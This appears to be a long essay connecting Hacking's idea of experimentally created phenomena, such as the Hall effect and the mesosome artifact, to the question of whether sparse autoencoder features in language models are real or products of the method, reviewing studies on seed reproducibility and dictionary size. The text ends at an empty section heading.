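Varying a procedure can show that a pattern depends on it, but some of the best-established results in physics also appear only in a suitable apparatus. Ian Hacking drew on such results in *The creation of phenomena* (1983), chapter 13 of *Representing and Intervening*. He argued that scientists often create the phenomena "which then become the centrepieces of theory", rather than discovering them in nature and then explaining them, as the usual view holds. If he was right, a dictionary feature isn't necessarily spurious just because it appears only when someone trains an SAE.

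### What did not exist before 1879

Hacking uses "phenomenon" to mean a noteworthy regularity that people can discern. Keyser (2017), in *Experimental effects and causal representations*, highlights Hacking's remarks on a near synonym, "effect". "Phenomenon" suggests someone who watches the stars without interfering, while "effect" suggests experimenters such as Compton and Curie, who intervened to produce a regularity and after whom physicists usually name effects. Hacking thinks that nature offers the mere observer few regularities apart from the movements of the stars and planets, because elsewhere many causes usually act at once and hide one another's contributions. Experimenters therefore spend much of their time producing an effect, refining it and learning to repeat it, and the effect often disappears when they change the conditions.

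His main example is the Hall effect. In 1879 the American physicist Edwin Hall passed an electric current along a strip of gold leaf, with a magnetic field at right angles to the leaf. A small voltage appeared across the strip, perpendicular to both the current and the field. The field pushes the moving charges to one side, where they build up until their own repulsion balances the push.

The size of the voltage is V = R·I·B/t. The experimenter sets the current I, the field strength B and the thickness t of the strip, while R, the Hall coefficient, depends on the material. For gold, the magnitude of R is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres per coulomb, so a current of 0.1 amperes through gold leaf 10⁻⁷ metres thick, in a field of 1 tesla, gives about 70 millionths of a volt. Copper of the same thickness would give a little over 50, and in zinc the voltage has the opposite sign.

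Hacking writes that the Hall effect "does not exist outside of certain kinds of apparatus". He qualifies this by saying that only such devices can embody the effect "at least in a pure state", and that if the same arrangement occurs somewhere in nature without intervening causes, the effect occurs there too. His claim is that the pure effect, a steady sideways voltage that varies regularly with the current and the field and that no other cause obscures, did not exist before 1879. He does not deny that gold already had a Hall coefficient or that magnetic fields already deflected moving charges.

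### Making a regularity or isolating a disposition

On a strong reading of Hacking's thesis, the apparatus creates the regularity itself. Before anyone built the device, there would have been no fact about what voltage gold would give in it, just as a game nobody has invented has no best opening move. On a weak reading, the gold was already disposed to produce the voltage under certain conditions, in the way that sugar is soluble even while it is dry. The apparatus supplied those conditions and kept other causes out.

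Hacking's own qualifications favour the weak reading. If an effect would occur wherever the arrangement occurs, with or without physicists, then its regularity does not come from them. In a review of Peter Galison's history of experimental physics, Hacking (1990) credits James Clerk Maxwell with a similar idea. Experimenters create phenomena by isolating the apparatus from "disturbing agents", and these phenomena do not occur in nature until people separate them from everything else that is going on. Separating a phenomenon in this way does not make up its behaviour.

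The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used Hall's discovery to make a related point, quoted in *Facts-Well-Put* (Baird and Nordmann, 1994). For Peirce, an experimentalist who speaks of "Hall's phenomenon" means "what surely will happen to everybody in the living future" who fulfils certain conditions, not an event that once happened to somebody. A claim of this kind can be true even when nobody is fulfilling the conditions.

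The history of the discovery also fits the weak reading better. According to *Discovery of Hall effect*, the physicist Henry Rowland had already looked for the effect, with an arrangement almost identical to Hall's later one, and failed to find it. A standard work of 1872 by Gustav Wiedemann even described a similar experiment as a demonstration that there was no such effect. The formula suggests how physicists could have missed it. In a metal plate a tenth of a millimetre thick, a thousand times thicker than gold leaf, the same current and field would give less than a tenth of a millionth of a volt. The voltage would have been there, but a less sensitive meter would not have detected it. Someone who holds the strong reading could say that these earlier physicists created the effect without noticing, but then they created it by fulfilling the conditions, whatever they believed about the outcome,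 and that is hard to distinguish from the weak reading.

Something close to Hall's arrangement also occurs in nature. About 100 kilometres above the magnetic equator, electric fields drive charges across the earth's magnetic field, and charge builds up along the upper and lower edges of a conducting layer of air, much as it does along the edges of the gold leaf. Geophysicists use this to explain a strong current called the equatorial electrojet, which presumably flowed long before 1879. Hacking could fairly answer that winds and collisions between particles keep this from being a pure case. That answer protects his claim about purity, but it doesn't support the idea that physicists made the regularity.

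Kroes (1994), in *Science, Technology and Experiments; The Natural versus the Artificial*, accepts that experimenters create phenomena, but only in a sense that preserves the distinction between the natural and the artificial. Hall, for example, decided whether and when the voltage in the Hall effect would appear, and he could make it larger by increasing the current. But he could not give gold the coefficient of zinc, and he had to find out how the gold would behave. Someone who designs a chair, by contrast, chooses most of the features that make it a chair.

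Keyser also discusses Nancy Cartwright's idea of a "nomological machine", a fixed arrangement of parts with stable capacities that produces regular behaviour in a stable enough environment. Cartwright thinks most of the regularities that scientists write down as laws come from such arrangements. Her idea gives Hacking's thesis a clear meaning that does not require the strong reading. The regular behaviour may exist only while the machine is running, but the parts have their capacities whether or not anyone has assembled it.

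### Is the Hall effect only a matter of data?

Bogen and Woodward answer Hacking in the sixth footnote of their article. They recognise that his notion of a phenomenon resembles their own, and they agree that physicists manufacture some phenomena, for instance in high-energy particle accelerators, but they deny that phenomena in general are manufactured. They suggest that the features Hacking ascribes to phenomena are more characteristic of data.

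This diagnosis fits some cases. Anyone who said that the CERN group had created neutral currents would probably be confusing the currents with the photographs.

The diagnosis does not fit the Hall effect. Hall's data were his instrument readings, which depended on his particular strip of gold, his magnet and the conditions on the day. The effect is distinct from those readings. Physicists have repeated it with many materials and many kinds of meter, and manufacturers sell sensors that rely on it. It has the stable, repeatable characteristics that Bogen and Woodward require of a phenomenon, though, as Hacking said, it is rare in pure form outside such devices. Rarity outside the laboratory is therefore not enough to classify something as data.

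Hacking is right about where the pure effect occurs, and Bogen and Woodward are right that its characteristics are not specific to one experimental occasion and that a theory of metals should explain them. These claims are compatible if we distinguish the disposition from its pure manifestation. The disposition matters more for deciding what an instrument reveals about its object, because two materials in the same device give different voltages, and the difference cannot come from the device.

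### Instruments that produce new things to observe

Bas van Fraassen came to a similar view of experiments from a different starting point. He is an empiricist who thinks that science can succeed without giving a true account of unobservable things. Keyser describes three roles that van Fraassen gave to instruments in 2008. An instrument may represent relations between natural phenomena, imitate a natural phenomenon under controlled conditions, or produce a phenomenon that people would not otherwise encounter. Van Fraassen calls instruments in this third role "engines of creation".

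One of van Fraassen's examples is the ball of sulphur that Otto von Guericke rotated and rubbed in the seventeenth century until it glowed. Electrical glows also occur in nature, but the connection between glow, rotation, friction and sulphur was new. Van Fraassen adds that the important finding is that the glow always occurs under certain general conditions. If those conditions also occur in nature, finding that out is a discovery. So he too allows that a single experiment can both produce a phenomenon and lead to a discovery.

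Van Fraassen disagrees with Hacking about microscopes. Hacking thought that microscopists have good reasons to believe in much of what they see, partly because they can manipulate it. Van Fraassen treats a microscope as an apparatus that produces new observable images rather than as a window onto an invisible world. Even someone who rejects this general scepticism can use his warning about imitation. Treating something produced in an apparatus as a copy of something in nature is a substantial theoretical claim, and the fact that the apparatus works well is not by itself evidence for it.

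Keyser asks how an effect that experimenters have produced can still teach them about causes. He proposes that they systematically change the conditions and record which changes alter the effect. If the effect survives a change in how they prepare the sample, that is some evidence that it does not come from the preparation. If it disappears, they have learned about a cause but do not yet know whether it belongs to the object or the equipment. Keyser would also have them report that they produced a property of the effect in a particular experimental system and described it in terms of a particular framework. A claim such as "This latent represents base64" omits both the system and the framework.

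### When everything has been adjusted to fit

In "The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences", in the collection *Science as Practice and Culture* (1992), Hacking later gave a reason to be cautious even about an effect that returns every time. As a laboratory science matures, he argued, its practitioners adjust their theories, apparatus and methods of data analysis to one another until all of them agree. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had already pointed out that someone who gets an unwelcome result can keep the theory and revise another assumption, such as one about how the instrument works. Hacking added that experimenters can also rebuild the instrument, or change how they select and process the data. The results are then stable partly because experimenters kept making changes until everything fit.

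Suppose a laboratory's staff own a hundred cheap thermometers and believe that lead melts at 324 degrees, when it melts at about 327.5. They test each thermometer in melting lead and throw away any that reads more than half a degree from 324. The thermometers they keep will continue to give a melting point of about 324. The staff could discover the mistake by testing these thermometers on something that played no part in the selection, such as melting ice, where thermometers that always read 3.5 degrees too low would show −3.5.

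Hacking's argument shows that stability is weaker evidence when the people who report it have also selected for it. SAE researchers face this problem when, like Bricken and colleagues, they choose among dictionaries partly by how interpretable the features seem. The argument does not imply that a laboratory can make any result stable. Many adjustments fail, and the staff would have kept no thermometers if none had given the value they expected.

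Some created effects have remained stable without this kind of mutual adjustment. Baird and Nordmann describe the pulse glass, a sealed glass tube with a bulb at each end, partly filled with water or alcohol and emptied of air. The pressure inside is so low that the warmth of a hand makes the liquid boil. Benjamin Franklin introduced scientists to the device in 1768 and saw in it something like perpetual motion. James Watt thought it showed how the boiling of water and the power of steam depend on pressure, while William Hyde Wollaston used a version of it to show how cold could travel from one bulb to the other. The phenomenon has stayed the same while the theories around it have changed, including Watt's now obsolete account of heat and steam. Agreement with those theories therefore can't explain its stability, though it could still depend on the glass.

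Some readers have wondered whether Hacking's 1992 essay retreated from his earlier realism about things such as electrons. *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes a passage in which he contrasts his earlier self with the sociologist Bruno Latour. He had not thought that anyone created electrons, but he "did think of the photoelectric effect being created, in a pure state". In this effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. His thesis thus applied to the effect but not to the particles involved in it.

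### What makes something an artifact

Scientists often accuse one another of mistaking an artifact for a result, but they have no agreed definition of an artifact. Moore (2022), in *Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts*, describes a dispute that the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen came across in a Princeton laboratory. Two synthetic biologists there had made something new out of biological parts without knowing exactly how, and they spent months trying to persuade reviewers that their main finding was a genuine result. When one reviewer called the finding an artifact, they replied that the reviewer had misunderstood what an artifact is.

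The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2004) gives one common meaning of the term, an experimental result that comes from the particular experimental arrangement and does not manifest the natural phenomenon under investigation. A result can depend on a special arrangement without being an artifact, as the Hall voltage does.

In "Experimental Artefacts" (2021), Dan-Cohen and the philosopher Carl Craver define artifacts in causal and pragmatic terms. Investigators rely on a chain of causes that runs from the thing they want to learn about to the record they obtain, and in an artifact some deviant process disturbs this chain. The definition is pragmatic because the right chain depends on what the investigators want to learn. Kidney stones, for example, produce sparkling patterns in ultrasound images. An anatomist who wants to know what a kidney looks like should treat the sparkles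 as artifacts, since nothing in the kidney sparkles. A doctor looking for stones can use them as evidence, since they show that something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way.

The pragmatic part is closer to Woodward's position than to McAllister's, because neither the doctor nor the anatomist chooses whether a stone is scattering the sound.

Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, defines an artifact as a conclusion that investigators draw when they wrongly believe that their data are reliable evidence for it. Her main example is a 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues on whether smiling makes people more amused. Some participants held a pen between their teeth, which contracts muscles used in smiling, and others held it with their lips. Those who used their teeth rated cartoons as slightly funnier.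 Feest argues that the artificiality of this setup is not in itself a defect. The inference that smiling increases amusement fails only if the pen did not affect the right muscles, if the ratings did not measure amusement, or if something else, such as a wish to please the experimenter, affected the outcome.

She also separates two meanings of "reliable". Psychologists often call a measurement reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, which it can do even if nobody knows what it measures. The laboratory that threw away most of its thermometers had this kind of reliability. In the more demanding sense, data are reliable only if the causes assumed in the inference produced them.

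The mesosome was an artifact of the techniques used to prepare bacteria for electron microscopy. For some years, biologists believed it was a previously unknown structure inside bacteria, because folds of membrane kept appearing in their images. Feest uses the case to show how investigators can manufacture what they mean to detect. Microscopists who froze bacteria rapidly, without first treating them with chemical fixatives, saw few of these folds or none.

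Hacking recommended comparing instruments that work on different physical principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains, he argued that we have better reason to believe in a structure in a cell if the same pattern appears under several kinds of microscope. For the mesosome, though, the important change was in the preparation, because a second electron microscope would have shown the same folds in the same fixed bacteria.

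### A three-way test

An investigator can sort these cases with two comparisons, one that changes the apparatus or the preparation but keeps the same object, and one that changes the object but keeps the same apparatus.

| Class of pattern | Same object, different apparatus | Same apparatus, different object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present without the apparatus | Other suitable methods also detect it | It changes or disappears | The planet orbiting 51 Pegasi |
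| Produced by the apparatus but dependent on the object | It appears only in the right arrangement | It changes in a regular way | The Hall voltage |
| Produced whatever the object is | It disappears when the fault is gone | It stays the same | The flashes that the Vienna observers reported with the source shielded |

No one can directly check what exists when there is no apparatus, so investigators have to infer that something belongs in the first class, usually because methods that share few assumptions all give evidence for it. A pattern can seem to belong in the third class because the investigator varied the object too little. Two gold strips of equal thickness give the same Hall voltage in the same device, and only a strip of another metal would show that the material matters.

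The mesosome belongs in the second class, along with the Hall effect, because the fixatives produce folds only in a bacterium with a membrane that can fold. The biologists would have correctly described a created effect if they had said that the treatment makes the membrane fold. They instead claimed that living bacteria contain the structure, and for that claim the folds were an artifact. To rule out an artifact, an investigator therefore has to show both that the pattern depends on the object and that the claim about the object matches how the pattern depends on it.

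An effect can also count as dependent on the object too easily. Wet clay is disposed to take the shape of a teapot when pressed into a teapot mould, and sand and water are not. Yet the shape comes from the mould, and the clay contributes only its ability to hold a shape and perhaps some shrinkage as it dries. The formula for the Hall effect separates the two contributions, because the experimenter sets the current I, the magnetic field B and the thickness t, while the metal determines the Hall coefficient R.

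For a dictionary feature, the network is the object, and the SAE and its settings are the apparatus. The training text needs separate treatment because it passes through the network before it reaches the SAE. Even if the sparsity penalty joined "blue" and "square" into one latent, that latent would still depend on the network, because the SAE might have nothing to combine if the network did not encode colour. An investigator would need evidence that the network also joins the two to claim that it represents blue squares as a distinct kind.

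## Which features come back when only the random seed changes?

Researchers choose a dictionary size because they expect it to suit the network, but they have no reason to prefer one seed to another. If two SAEs differ only in their seed and only one has a latent for blue squares, the network and the training text can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both. Retraining with new seeds is therefore a simple way to vary the procedure while keeping the network fixed.

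### How to count the latents that return

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 411 in one dictionary has no special connection with latent 411 in another. Researchers therefore compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For directions of length 1, it can be calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, "blue square", at (0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.6 with "blue", at (1, 0), and 0.8 with "square", at (0, 1).

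Most of the seed studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This threshold is well above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions seldom have a similarity above 0.1. But it is lenient, because it would count "square" and "blue square" as the same.

The researchers also need a rule for pairing latents. Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, have three latents each, with these similarities:

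| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Always taking the best remaining pair matches A1 with B1 (0.95) and A2 with B2 (0.75), which leaves A3 with B3 (0.40). At a threshold of 0.65, two latents return. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. It keeps A1 with B1 but matches A2 with B3 (0.72) and A3 with B2 (0.68), which raises the total from 2.10 to 2.35, and all three latents return at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, two latents return under either method.

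A third rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share the same neighbour. At 0.70, two of A's latents have a match in B, while all three of B's have a match in A.

In real dictionaries, the pairing rule seems to matter little, but the threshold matters a great deal. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two SAEs for the same layer of the language model Qwen3-8B and counted 73 per cent of the latents as shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49 per cent at 0.5 and 18 per cent at 0.7.

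Researchers also differ in what they report. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average similarity of each latent to its nearest neighbour, the share of latents for which this similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that also have matching detectors. A statement such as "30 per cent of features return" therefore means little unless it comes with the rule for counting a feature as returned.

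### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strict rule. They trained two top-k SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same partner by direction and by detector, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. They found that 42 per cent of the latents were shared, compared with 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

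Most latents fell clearly on one side of the threshold. They either had a close partner in the other dictionary or were assigned one that had little to do with them, and Paulo and Belrose call the second kind "orphans". Shared latents were on average easier to describe, but many orphans also had good descriptions. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model using this description to predict which passages would activate the latent scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent's assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a second run would find the same latent.

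Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35 per cent of latents had no partner in any of the eight other dictionaries. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of having a partner in each dictionary, only about 1 per cent would have none (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, with some returning in most runs and others hardly ever.

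They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features a model really uses. The second claim is well supported, since a dictionary that lacks so many of its twin's interpretable latents can't be complete. But the result doesn't show that 70 per cent of the latents in Llama's dictionary are artifacts. The overlap was greater in smaller dictionaries, with fewer active latents per token and after longer training, so the figure applies to one combination of settings. An orphan may also correspond to something in the network that the other SAE missed.

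### A score for each latent

A single percentage for a pair of dictionaries hides the differences between latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) scored each latent separately. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each and k = 64, changing only the starting weights. A latent's score is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if its score is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if its score is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

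About 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable, and the average score was about 0.75. This looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's result but does not conflict with it, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and a different network, and compared directions but not detectors.

They also tested what the latents contribute by removing some from the SAE. They measured how much worse the SAE rebuilt the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when its activations were replaced with the rebuilt ones. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active on fewer tokens (0.18 per cent on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones). This more than made up for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable latents still did far less damage on both measures.

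The language model that labelled the latents also described the two groups differently. It used the word "substring" for 39 per cent of the unstable latents and 11 per cent of the stable ones, and "phrase" for 4 per cent of the unstable latents and 32 per cent of the stable ones. Unstable latents seem to respond more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

The latents that fail to return may be unnecessary for the average token, but a latent with little average effect can still matter on the rare occasions when it is active. Rare latents are also less reproducible. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) compared top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent had 0.96. A company that wanted to monitor a model for deception would probably rely on a rare, and therefore less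 reproducible, latent.

### Do ReLU or top-k SAEs agree more?

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the older design, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, shared more latents across seeds than top-k SAEs with about the same number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. With about 62 latents active per token, 81 per cent of the latents in the older design were stable and 0.3 per cent were unstable. However, these SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, accounting for 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for top-k SAEs with 64 active latents.

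Song and colleagues reported the opposite ranking, with top-k SAEs among the most consistent of the seven designs they tried. They measured the average similarity of matched pairs rather than the share above a threshold, and the two measures can rank dictionaries differently. If six of ten latents in one dictionary have a similarity of 0.95 and the other four have 0.1, the share above 0.7 is 60 per cent and the average is 0.61. If five latents in another dictionary have 0.95 and five have 0.6, the share is lower, at 50 per cent, but the average is higher, at 0.78.

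The measure may not explain the whole disagreement. Song and colleagues also tuned each design for the highest agreement they could get, and found that the older design had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average agreement.

The studies' results are more consistent for k, with a smaller share of features stable at higher values. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the stable share fell from 62 per cent at k = 32 to 50 per cent at k = 80. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three values of k on Pythia-70m. The share of latents with a match in both of the other dictionaries was 64 per cent at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and only 3 per cent at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were never active, but even among the active ones the share was only about 16 per cent.

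A likely reason is that a larger k allows more equally good descriptions of the same activation, as when "blue" and "square" together did as well as "blue square" at k = 2. When several dictionaries do equally well, the starting weights can determine which one training produces.

### How a plane can return without its axes

A latent may fail to return because the second SAE learned nothing similar, or because it divided the same region of activation space differently. Suppose one SAE has latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second has (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which is the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The activation (1, 3) is 1 times the first direction plus 3 times the second in the first dictionary, and 2.83 times the first direction plus 1.41 times the second in the second dictionary. Both descriptions are exact, apart from rounding, and both use two latents, so the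 training objective of a top-k SAE with k = 2 doesn't favor either for this activation. The two pairs of latents span the same plane, although they have no direction in common.

The usual threshold of 0.7 would miss this difference, because the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707. In higher dimensions the similarity can fall further. For example, rotating four perpendicular directions in four dimensions can give each new direction a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one, so none of the old directions would count as returning.

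Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the variation between seeds is of this kind. The directions of the unstable latents were spread over fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents. The main dimensions that the unstable directions occupied in one run also captured the unstable directions in other runs well. However, by the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable directions still cover 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59 per cent of the squared length of an average direction, so agreement between subspaces of this size is less impressive than agreement between planes.

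Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were spread out generally, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 had an average score of only about 0.25, although the SAEs found similar subspaces for them. All 100 directions were used to build the activations, so a direction can fail to return without being an artifact. The researchers acknowledge that the test shows the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all those found in language models.

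The same idea could cast doubt on the stable latents. If many directions crowd into one region, a latent might pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues looked into this after they found that crowded latents return more often than isolated ones. If one picks a stable and an unstable latent at random, the stable one is the more crowded about 82 per cent of the time. They had expected the reverse, because they thought training would have to recover an isolated direction with every seed, while a crowded region would leave room to rotate.

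To check whether these matches were real, they compared the tokens on which the latents were active. The values of matched latents had a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for a latent and its second-best match. They also rotated one dictionary at random, which kept its crowded regions but destroyed any real correspondence. After the rotation, no latent reached 0.7. Stable latents therefore seem to respond to the same things in different runs. This is compatible with the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues, whose explanation is about the latents that do not return.

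### Does longer training help?

Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers stop training too early, but longer training does not seem to remove it altogether. Lim and colleagues tested the effect of longer training at k = 64. They compared latents that matched in both of the other dictionaries (stable) with those that matched in neither, and left out the rest. Among the latents they compared, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues continued to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

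To find out how many activations an SAE needs for training, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, SAEs that cap the total number of active latents in each batch had 2 per cent of their latents in common with the reference at 5 million activations, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. ReLU SAEs had 28, 41 and 47 per cent in common. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary's features would stay the same with more training data.

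These figures are weaker evidence about seeds than they may seem, because Ghosh and colleagues varied the number of activations and do not report how far two SAEs with different seeds would agree at 500 million. Without that comparison, 29 per cent could be far below the best possible agreement or fairly close to it. Some of the agreement may also come from shared starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs of latents they describe as examples, both latents have the same number, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. With at least 16,000 latents in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent.

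The seed studies have a milder version of this problem. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fed the activations to every SAE in the same order. As Lim and colleagues point out, this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so the latents may be somewhat less reproducible than reported.

### Making dictionaries agree

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between runs routinely. If latents change from run to run, someone has to label each new dictionary from scratch, and other researchers cannot easily replicate a finding about a particular latent. They reject the view that SAEs can't agree much better across runs, citing the average similarity of 0.80 they reached with top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M.

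They also treat agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, which nobody can measure directly in a language model. Toy experiments show that either can be high while the other is low. In one of theirs, the activations came from 80 known directions and the SAEs had 160 latents. The SAEs found the known directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreed with one another only at 0.77, because each had spare latents that it could use in different ways.

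Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, report the opposite case. They built activations from 100 known directions and trained ordinary top-k SAEs with 100 latents on them. The SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 with one another, but only 0.48 with the known directions. This can happen if the SAEs err in similar ways. If the true direction is at 0 degrees and two SAEs put it at 50 and 60 degrees, their similarity is 0.98 with each other, but only 0.64 and 0.5 with the true direction.

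Wang and colleagues propose ordered SAEs as a remedy. During training, they reconstruct the activation from only the first latents in the list, and vary how many they use. The earliest latents are used nearly every time, so they come to represent whatever helps most often. On the same toy activations, ordered SAEs had a similarity of 0.81 with the known directions and 0.66 with one another.

However, those activations suited the method, because some of the known directions occurred much more often than others, which gave them a natural order. On Gemma-2-2B, where the true directions are unknown, the first thousand or so latents of ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds than those of a less strictly ordered design, but the whole dictionary of 4,096 latents agreed less well.

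*Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of vision models, restricts the directions themselves. In an ordinary SAE a direction can point anywhere, and the study found that small changes to the set of images could change the dictionary considerably. In an Archetypal SAE, every direction has to be a weighted average of activations from the sample, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This makes the dictionaries more stable. The directions would match the network's features if those features resembled averages of typical activations, but otherwise the SAEs would agree on directions that are not the network's features.

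Selection can also produce agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed duplicates, built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A high stability score for such a dictionary is partly a result of the selection, because its latents were chosen for recurring. But those latents had already recurred across separately trained SAEs that nobody had designed to agree, and that earlier agreement is better evidence than the score.

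*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, treats an average similarity of about 0.35 between dictionaries trained with different seeds as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. This is reasonable if any sparse decomposition that reconstructs the activations well counts as valid. It is less helpful for deciding whether the network itself represents a particular feature, since one dictionary may contain that feature and another may not.

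Agreement between runs can also come entirely from the method. Two SAEs trained from the same seed on the same activations in the same order will have identical dictionaries, whatever the network. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for its Gemma 2 models. They suspect the shared seed helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

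A better test is to change the network and keep the method. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable, and most were unstable, although many still received good scores for their descriptions. This is the best evidence that the agreement between ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 does not come from the method alone. It does not show the same for ordered or Archetypal SAEs, whose added constraints would still apply to a random network. If their latents agreed just as well there, the constraints would be the likely reason.

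## Does a larger dictionary find finer features or different ones?

Researchers often see feature splitting when they increase the number of latents in a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in a small dictionary, but separate latents in a larger one for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text.

The larger dictionary may show the same structure in finer detail, as a map of provinces shows the divisions within countries. Each narrow latent should then belong to one broad latent. Alternatively, each dictionary size may divide up the activations differently, as maps of countries and of river basins divide up the same land. Some latents in the larger dictionary should then combine parts of several latents in the smaller one. In either case, the larger dictionary could also contain features that the smaller one missed.

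### Moving latents between dictionaries

Base64 fits the first reading, but it is only one case. Leask and colleagues compared whole dictionaries to test the conjecture that a large enough SAE finds a network's true set of features, which they call "canonical". They tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether their latents are atomic, meaning indivisible. The seed experiments are evidence about whether such a set is unique.

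Leask and colleagues test completeness with SAE stitching, which relies on an SAE's reconstruction being a sum with one term for each active latent. A researcher can therefore add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and see how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the small SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented the same thing and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, if a small SAE rebuilds the activation (1, 0) as (0.9, 0), adding a near-copy of the same latent gives (1.8, 0), and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.64.

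Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as novel if that similarity was below 0.7. They used a threshold of 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which had 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They chose both thresholds after exploratory analysis, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the general pattern.

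Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel relative to a dictionary of 768, and adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the share of latents that are novel after a doubling in size at about a third. One novel latent responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error is 3.29 when this latent is active and 2.70 when it is not, a gap twice as large as the larger dictionary's. The smaller dictionary's error, which McAllister would call noise, therefore contains a pattern that the larger dictionary describes.

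Ordinary variation between runs probably explains little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. The figure was 57 per cent when they went from 768 latents to 1,536.

They then replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with similar latents from the larger one. These swaps nearly always reduced the number of active latents, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the swaps raised or lowered the error. Some of the replacement latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as expected under the second reading.

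Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It cannot show that every dictionary is incomplete, but the results don't suggest a size at which the error stops falling. The error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, and the last doubling reduced it by about 6 per cent.

### Taking latents apart

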